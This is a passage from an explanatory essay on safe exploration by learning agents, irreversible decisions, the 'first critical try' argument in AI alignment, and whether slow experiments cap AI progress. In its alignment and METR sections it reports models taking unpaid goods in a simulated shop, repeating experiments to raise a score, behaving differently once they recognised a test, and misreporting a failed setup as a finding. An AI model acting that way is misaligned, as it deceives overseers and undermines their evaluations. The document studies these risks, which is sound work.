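where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the model in which the event brings ruin. If w is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999%. For a danger that takes a long description, w could be far smaller, and the agent would need to be more pessimistic still.

So much pessimism would stop the agent from learning anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose the next action, mostly when the mentor might do much better. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it.

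The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the full calculation is far too large for any real computer unless the models are very simple. The mentor can still cause a disaster that the agent would have avoided. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough never to cause new kinds of accidents may also avoid producing new kinds of cures.

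### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the mentor a larger role. At every step, the agent can act by itself or ask what the mentor would do. It tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A 99.9% chance per step leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent therefore has to make its total risk shrink, whereas ordinary learning methods only reduce the average loss per step.

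Having a mentor to ask isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there are many kinds of situation, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help an agent choose in any other. An agent that asks the mentor about only a few of them must guess in the rest. Plaut and his co-authors prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

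The agent can succeed if two further conditions hold. An action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that an ordinary learning method could learn. The agent then mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's strategy. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and asks for help if not. Over time, its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero.

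They approach zero slowly. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world with irreversible mistakes. Leaving out constant factors, the number of questions grows as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where T is the number of decisions and n the number of features that describe a situation. For a million decisions, that comes to about 32,000 questions with one feature, 178,000 with three and 534,000 with ten. A doctor who supervised an AI surgeon on those terms would save little work. The researchers say the method isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, though examples collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

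Sometimes no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent whose only safe choice is to do nothing. The agent experiments only in situations familiar enough that an error can't be catastrophic. If every situation is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be more useful if the learner finds something out in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to decisions such as whether to build on wild land. People who preserve the land now can still build on it later, but they can't restore it once they have built.

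Suppose that building on a piece of land yields 10, while preserving it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. Someone who has to decide now should build, because preserving is worth only 9 on average. If they can learn the true value first, they will preserve the land when that is worth 18 and build otherwise, for an average of (18 + 10) / 2 = 14. Learning first is therefore worth 4, so waiting is better if the loss from delay is less than that.

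Economists call this gain quasi-option value. A planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will miss it and build too readily. But irreversibility isn't always a reason to wait. If building yielded 20, it would be the right choice whatever the land proved to be worth, and learning first would have no value. Waiting is also pointless if no new information will arrive, as the OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* points out. The chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than other questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

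Delay can cause irreversible harm too. A government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime.

The answer also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher's result but distinguish learning while waiting from learning by acting. Biologists can study a forest's plants for possible medicines while the forest stands. But an oil company can't tell whether there is enough oil under the seabed without drilling, so it should usually drill a few exploratory wells before it commits to more.

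A small start can preserve most of the value of learning. In the example above, suppose only building can show what the land is worth, but building on a tenth of it is enough. If preservation proves valuable, the owner preserves the rest and gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. If not, the owner builds on the rest and gets 10. The average is 13.6, almost as good as learning for free. But this assumes a tenth of the building does only a tenth of the damage, which would be wrong if the first road drove away a rare bird.

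### Mars landings and Starship

Spacecraft engineers sometimes face trials they cannot undo. When NASA's Curiosity rover reached Mars in 2012, it had about seven minutes to slow from roughly 20,000 kilometres an hour to a stop. A radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so engineers there could not intervene. The project had cost about $2.5 billion, and there was no second rover to send if this one crashed.

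The Curiosity rover was too heavy for the airbags that had protected earlier Mars rovers. Instead, a hovering platform with rocket engines lowered it to the ground on cords, which nobody had tried on Mars before. Engineers couldn't rehearse the entire landing on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air is about a hundred times as dense, so they tested the parts separately. They opened the parachute in a huge wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet. They combined the results in thousands of simulated landings, and the real landing worked on the first attempt.

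Engineers can replace one expensive trial with many affordable ones by testing parts separately. If a spacecraft landing has 20 steps and each works 99.5% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 90%. By the rule of three, it takes 600 tests without a failure to show that a step is that reliable. Engineers can repeat many of these tests on Earth, but they can't practise the whole landing there.

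The calculation assumes that the parts don't interfere with each other. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its parts did. When its legs unfolded, the jolt most likely triggered the sensors that detect touchdown, so the computer shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had tested unfolding the legs, but with the sensors wired wrongly. They fixed the wiring and didn't repeat the test.

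A test can also be too easy. In 2014 and 2015, NASA tested large new parachutes at supersonic speed high above the Earth. Both tore, although the design had withstood greater loads in slower tests. So before the next rover, Perseverance, flew to Mars, engineers used rockets to test its parachute in air about as thin as that of Mars.

SpaceX took the opposite approach with Starship, its giant reusable rocket. It built a series of rockets and flew them with nobody aboard, expecting to lose some. The first full rocket broke up about four minutes after launch in April 2023. On the fifth flight, 18 months later, the launch tower caught the returning booster in its mechanical arms. Each explosion destroyed a rocket, but the company could study the data and fly the next one.

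Learning from failures that can't be undone works only if the losses stay small compared with what the learner has left. SpaceX couldn't have risked losing Starships in test flights with astronauts on board. The tests also put outsiders at risk. When a Starship broke up in January 2025, debris fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands and airliners had to change course.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humanity will face an irreversible trial in AI alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. Eventually somebody will run a system strong enough to do so. It will have abilities and opportunities that none of the tested systems had, and if its alignment fails, nobody will be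 left to correct the mistake. The methods therefore have to work on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

Yudkowsky says the problem could be solved with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but simple, robust solutions often take a long time to find. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through a complicated function called the sigmoid. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. The delay did little harm, because a poor choice of function only produced a network that performed poorly.

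Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks what it means to say that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, and whether that is true. If a system can take control permanently and does so, the failure is final almost by definition. The main disagreement is about how much people can learn beforehand.

The main reply is that weaker systems also fail, and people survive those failures and learn from them. In Andon Labs' simulated shop, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In Epoch AI's research test, Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical experiments to get a better score. Both failures revealed a fault and did little harm. If capability grows in small steps, the first dangerous system should also resemble the harmless one before it, so methods that worked on the earlier system would have a good chance of working again. Developers can also release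 systems gradually, as Waymo did with its cars.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The response accepts that AI systems might plausibly take over, but rejects the book's argument that this is more than 98% likely. That position is reasonable, because having only one attempt makes a failure more serious but doesn't by itself make it likely. The Curiosity rover, for example, had only one attempt at landing on Mars and landed safely.

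But Mars was an easier case in two ways. Engineers could calculate the forces on the spacecraft from well-understood physics, whereas no such theory predicts what a new AI system will do. A parachute also can't recognise that it is being tested, while Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that Andon Labs' test was a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

A clean test record is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one misbehaves in 90% of tests. After three tests without misbehaviour, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 0.1%. Now suppose a dangerous system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 9% of tests, and after three clean tests the chance that the system is dangerous is still 43%.

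A commenter in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* argues that today's best systems probably detect when people are testing them, and that a system that predicts a takeover would fail may have no reason to attempt one. Its good behaviour would then reveal little about a later system that could succeed. Failures in weaker systems are better evidence, because they show faults that developers have to fix.

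The methods for safe exploration run into the same difficulty. A takeover cannot be undone, so Moldovan and Abbeel's rule excludes any system that might attempt one, unless the chance is small enough to accept. Asking a mentor works only if similar situations call for similar actions, and the two sides disagree about whether the first dangerous system will be similar to earlier ones. It also requires a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

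In the essay the commenter was answering, the company Mechanize complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could prove wrong. This is partly fair, because nobody can safely test the last step of their argument, but people can test the earlier steps. Before training each new model, developers could write down which faults they expect and which existing fixes they think will still work. Repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky. A long run of correct predictions would support the reply, but it couldn't rule out a change at the point where a takeover becomes possible.

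Fisher and Hanemann's distinction helps to judge what developers could gain by pausing before that point. They already have systems that fail in instructive ways, so they could learn a good deal without building a stronger one. But some faults may appear only in more capable systems. A pause would also delay any benefits from those systems, and it would reduce the danger much less if other developers carried on.

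## How fast can real-world capability grow if experiments stay slow?

Developers can make an AI system think faster by running it on better chips, but a drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year however fast the AI thinks. People who study AI's future draw different conclusions from this. Some expect AI to automate most work within a year or so of speeding up its own research, while others expect that to take decades.

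### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the rest. Amdahl was thinking of programs that run partly on many processors at once, but the rule, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

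Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven years of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the three years shrink to 11 days and the project takes 7.03 years, only 1.42 times as fast as before. Making thinking 10,000 times faster instead would save just another 11 days. For the lung drug rentosertib, even an instant search for the target and molecule would have made the whole project only 1.16 times as fast.

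### How better thinking could change the experiments

Amdahl's law gives the right answer if researchers keep running the same experiments in the same order. But a better thinker might choose different experiments. Suppose the seven years of experiments are seven one-year rounds. The figures in the table are made up, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Rounds | Delay per round | Whole project |
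|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 12 months | 10 years |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 7 | 12 months | 7.03 years |
| Better predictions make two rounds unnecessary | 5 | 12 months | 5.03 years |
| More trials side by side save another two | 3 | 12 months | 3.03 years |
| A surrogate outcome halves the delay | 3 | 6 months | 1.53 years |

Faster thinking accounts for only about a third of the time saved. The rest comes from needing fewer rounds and shorter ones.

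How much of this is realistic depends on the field. Better predictions save the most trials where the AI already has relevant knowledge, as Gemini did when it adapted published recipes for semiconductors. Running more trials side by side costs more money and, in medicine, takes more patients. A surrogate outcome can mislead, as it did with heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients. And no project can take less time than one round of experiments. Transformer gives the extreme example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

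Researchers can also start more projects. A laboratory that runs ten independent seven-year projects at once gets ten results after seven years instead of one. If each project needs the result of the one before, the ten take 70 years. Most science falls between these two cases, so extra projects help if there are enough staff and equipment to run them. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, many scientists already had more ideas than they could test.

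### The speed-limit view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and people's adoption of those products. They write that methods can improve very quickly, while products and adoption take much longer.

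The main example is the driverless car. Its developers used a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. This took over two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much more driving each new version could do than the last.

The contrast isn't quite fair. AlphaZero's few hours of training leave out the decades people spent inventing its methods, and both technical difficulty and danger held back the cars. A developer who started work on the cars today with current methods would need less time, but still far more than a few hours.

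Companies also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which customers pay late or which machine is unreliable. An AI system would have to learn this on the job, separately in each industry and perhaps in each company. Laws and privacy concerns may prevent it from applying what it learns in one company to another.

Quick tests on old records can fail to show that a tool won't work in practice. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was an excellent clue in old records, but a doctor who is already prescribing antibiotics for sepsis no longer needs the prediction.

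Narayanan and Kapoor think the limit is even stricter for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the effects of a new drug or tax. An AI system would have to experiment on people to gain that knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments grow rapidly.

Adoption adds further delay. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because they had to rearrange their factories and retrain their workers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that even AI that improves itself would bring benefits and risks only when people put it to use, and that many of the limits on its power would lie outside the system.

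Other sceptics doubt that AI will even improve itself quickly. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that take experience to learn, from designing experiments to running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of this experience exists only in people's heads, and some of the necessary studies haven't happened yet. Reed imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains the job aloud. An AI company would need months of recordings before it could begin, its first attempt to use them would fail, and delays like these could add several years.

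The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. Companies that supply training data already have trouble finding experts. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. McIntyre says the supply of top specialists is limited and that rushing the work produces "slop".

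### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, whose argument about computing power came up earlier, answers these objections in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Davidson agrees that today's AI would need a vast amount of data to learn every job, but doesn't expect companies to teach jobs to today's AI. The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes as good as people at AI research.
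2. It then improves AI software ever faster inside a data centre, in a software intelligence explosion.
3. One result is a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does.
4. AI companies use it to learn the world's other jobs from a few months of recordings.

Davidson is least confident about the data for the first step. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement, so companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of their work. Davidson accepts that this could cause a significant delay, so Davidson and Reed disagree less on this point than they seem to.

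Davidson doesn't think the second step needs ever more data once it begins, because better software gets the same ability from less data and computing power. But one thing that would slow it down is the lack of human writing about new AI designs. Today's models can work with the transformer, the network design behind them, largely because people have produced millions of tutorials, discussions and programs involving it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and the AI may be worse at working with its own design than with the transformer. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. An AI can write its own tutorials, but that uses computing power, and models often learn less from such material than from human writing.

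The other difficulty is that once AI is better than the best experts, companies can no longer improve their data by hiring better experts, as they can now. The AI has to create better examples than any that exist. Davidson thinks this is possible, since a hard problem is often easier to set and check than to solve, but expects it to be slower. Davidson would be surprised if the data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

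For the third step, Davidson points out that learning from few examples must be possible, since people already do it. An AI might do it through better training, by learning within its context window, or by practising on examples it generates itself, as EfficientZero did on Atari games. If none of these worked, it could search for a new approach. Davidson admits that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn in training than they used to. This step also depends on inventing new training methods, and the models in Owen and Bye's test did poorly at that.

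### Do learning methods transfer?

Davidson argues that a learning method developed on computer tasks could also work in the messy real world, even if the networks it trained on those tasks don't. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same learning method produced a strong Go network. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot arms. Similarly, the human brain can learn string theory, though it evolved among hunters.

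The distinction between games and real-world experiments is correct and important, but the examples don't settle how fast real-world capability can grow. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go because all three have perfect simulators and nearly free trials. The same method could in principle learn to treat patients, but it would be useless if it needed 44 million of them. The answer depends on whether a method that needs few trials on a computer also needs few in a hospital.

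Practice on computer tasks may not fully prepare a learner for real-world experiments, because many of these tasks, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, have almost no noise. The learner would still have to learn when to distrust a single result.

An AI company would also be going from tidy problems to the physical world, which is the reverse of what happened with the human brain. Evolution shaped the brain in a noisy physical world where mistakes could be fatal, and the brain then turned out to work on tidy abstract problems.

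Companies would have one large advantage over evolution, because they could measure how well a method transfers and improve it. Davidson suggests developing the method on code and mathematics, then testing how quickly it learns the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a badly designed government computer system. The developers would also include a few real-world tasks. This is a sensible test, because a method that learned such different things quickly would probably learn many office jobs quickly too. For jobs with long delays or rare disasters, the few real-world tasks would be much more informative than the rest.

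### What a thousand recorded workers could teach

In the last step, Davidson imagines that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras. Within four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job (1,000 × 4 / 12 ≈ 333).

This wouldn't be impossibly expensive. At 40 hours a week, four months is about 690 hours, so an extra $10 an hour for 1,000 workers comes to $6.9 million per job. Covering all of the more than 800 occupations that American statisticians distinguish would bring the total to about $5.5 billion. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data.

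But none of those 333 years contains a stretch longer than four months. This hardly matters for a cashier or a bookkeeper, who sees the result of most actions within days, but it matters a great deal for somebody who runs drug trials. If every patient takes the drug for 52 weeks, no recording will follow any patient from first dose to last. A clever learner could piece together much of the routine from recordings of the beginning of one trial and the end of another, but it wouldn't see which early decisions led to good results unless the company also handed over its old records.

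Recordings also show only what people chose to do, so an AI that acts differently has to find out for itself what happens. Google's grasping robots likewise needed some practice with the latest version of their own strategy to remove most of their remaining failures. An AI that learns a job from recordings will probably need similar practice, and somebody has to bear the consequences of its mistakes.

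Davidson mainly worries that companies will refuse to share their data, because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. An AI company could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or promise to use the resulting AI only for that customer. The second arrangement is easier to accept, but the AI then learns more slowly, because it can't combine data from many companies. Employees may also resist training their own replacements. Davidson guesses that AI will still learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, since a company that held out would lose business to rivals that didn't.

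### Delays that don't shrink

Davidson argues that data problems would slow every step of the explosion but wouldn't stop it from speeding up. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the first takes 18 months, but each later one still takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

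That reasoning fails for a handicap of fixed length. The last row of the table adds a six-month experiment to every step.

| | First step | Tenth step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 12 months | 0.9 months | 45 months |
| Every step 50% longer | 18 months | 1.4 months | 68 months |
| Six months added to every step | 18 months | 6.9 months | 105 months |

Both handicaps raise the first step to 18 months, but by the tenth step one is trivial and the other accounts for nearly all of the time. That second handicap limits the AI to at most two steps a year, however clever it becomes.

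Davidson's conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold for software than for fields where every improvement needs a slow experiment. AI research also has to wait for training runs, but better software can shorten these, whereas nothing similar will shorten a pregnancy or a growing season. AI could become extremely good at mathematics and programming while medicine improves only a few times faster than it does now.

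### Amodei, Silver and Sutton

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that experiments take time, but predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

This tenfold speed-up would require the seven years of experiments in the ten-year project above to shrink to less than one, so Amodei's forecast depends far more on better experiments than on faster thinking. He argues that experiments could improve because much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and people could have made many of these years earlier. More talent might therefore produce more such discoveries in the same laboratories.

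Amodei also argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. By Lehr's rule, a drug with three times the effect needs only a ninth as many patients, which would save much of the time spent on recruitment. But a trial would still need ten years to show whether the drug is safe for that long. Tenfold faster progress seems possible for diseases in which a good drug helps within weeks, but much less likely for ageing.

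Silver and Sutton also expect a great deal from AI, but they think it will have to test its ideas against the world. In their 2025 preprint, they predict that data from AI's own experience will eventually dwarf the data it gets from people. An AI trained only on human thought would inherit human errors. If it had learned from people 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits. People got beyond such ideas by testing them.

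They add that trials of a new drug will still take time, and that the time physical experience takes "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. They count this among the safety benefits of learning from experience.

Slow experiments would hold back some kinds of progress much more than others. Silver and Sutton list sales, exam results and carbon dioxide levels among the signals an AI could learn from. A shop knows its sales within minutes, a student waits months for an exam result, and the atmosphere responds to a climate policy over decades. An AI that is rewriting its own training code doesn't have to wait for any of these. Slow experiments would therefore limit AI's progress in medicine or farming more than its self-improvement, unless building better AI turned out to require a lot of physical experience.

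### Transfer from simulated to messy tasks

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI risk, and Narayanan tried to work out what evidence would settle their disagreement. They agreed that much depends on whether skills learned in games, code and other simulated tasks transfer to messy real ones.

Cotra suggests that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. If each example is a week of a lawyer's work, Davidson's 1,000 recorded workers could supply 10,000 examples in ten weeks, but ten million would take them 192 years. Both sides could therefore be right about how data works and still predict very different dates, because they expect different amounts of transfer from games to real work.

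Narayanan says the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that developers had created wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. The fusion plasma controller trained in simulation was already one narrow example. But physicists had accurate equations for the magnetic forces, and no comparable equations exist for a task like planning a wedding.

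The later evidence is mixed. Language models have learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, which suggests that many of their skills transfer between computer tasks. The models that started real businesses for Andon Labs lost money, but the test was too short to show whether their skills had failed to transfer.

### The cost of errors

Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors matter as much as the difficulty of collecting data. An AI that writes a research report is useful even if it makes mistakes, because the reader can ignore a bad paragraph. But a mistake by an AI that shops for its user can waste the user's money.

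Suppose an assistant saves its user $5 worth of time on each task. If a mistake costs $10, the assistant is worth using as long as it makes mistakes on less than half of its tasks. If a mistake costs $500, the rate has to be below 1%, and by the rule of three the user would need 300 tasks without a mistake to be reasonably sure of that. When mistakes are more expensive, the assistant therefore has to be more reliable, and checking that it is takes longer.

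Cotra thinks reliability could improve suddenly. People are reliable partly because they notice their own mistakes and learn from a few examples. An AI with both abilities might not need millions of trials to remove its errors one by one. Narayanan replies that slow improvement is the most likely outcome but not a certain one, and says a reliable shopping agent would be "super convincing" even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

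So far, models are not very good at noticing their own mistakes. In a pilot experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

Even if an AI learned as quickly as a person, showing that it was safe would still be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but nobody knows by then whether that teenager will ever kill someone. People would want much stronger evidence about an AI that learned equally fast, because it would drive millions of identical cars. Showing by road tests alone that those cars kill no more often than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death.

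### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

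This is faster than many forecasters expected. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this guess was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (margin of error 5.3 to 66 hours). November's result is close to the January guess after all, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

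If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. But METR counts hours of work, not hours of waiting. A biologist may spend 20 hours of work on an experiment that takes three months because the cells grow slowly, and an AI that did that work perfectly would still have to wait for the cells.

METR also added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

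The strongest evidence for Davidson's first two steps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

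Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Still, a doubling is what we should expect at an early stage if Davidson's argument is right, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that missing data already holds AI research back. It provides little evidence about fields where experiments take longer than a training run.

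### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video, and game design. Human judges compared each result with the work a professional had delivered. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. About 13 months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, released only a couple of months earlier, scored about 21%.

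This counts against the view that AI would take decades to handle messy work. The projects came from paying clients, and no automatic check could grade them. But this kind of real-world work suits AI best, because everything happens on a computer and a bad result harms nobody. Even here, delivering unusable plans to three clients in five is too high a failure rate for a freelancer to stay in business.

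The rise also doesn't show whether Davidson or Patel is right about data. The models may have learned general skills that transferred to architecture and video, or their developers may have bought many expert demonstrations in those fields. Davidson mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Cotra finds transfer hard to measure because companies rarely publish what their models were trained on.

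AI models look less capable when Epoch AI tests them on its own work. In the first round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98% for the model on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but the model met only 65% of Epoch's requirements.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in November, models still fell short of the standard for employees, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

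Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements, which may put it close to replacing an employee or still quite far from it, depending on how hard the remaining 18% is. Epoch's staff already partly automate one simple chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

None of these tests measures how much real experience a model needs to learn a new job, which is what Davidson and the sceptics disagree about most. An employer could measure it by choosing a job absent from the model's training data, giving the same supervision to the model and to several new employees, and counting the weeks until each can work without help. Mistakes in that job would have to show up within those weeks.
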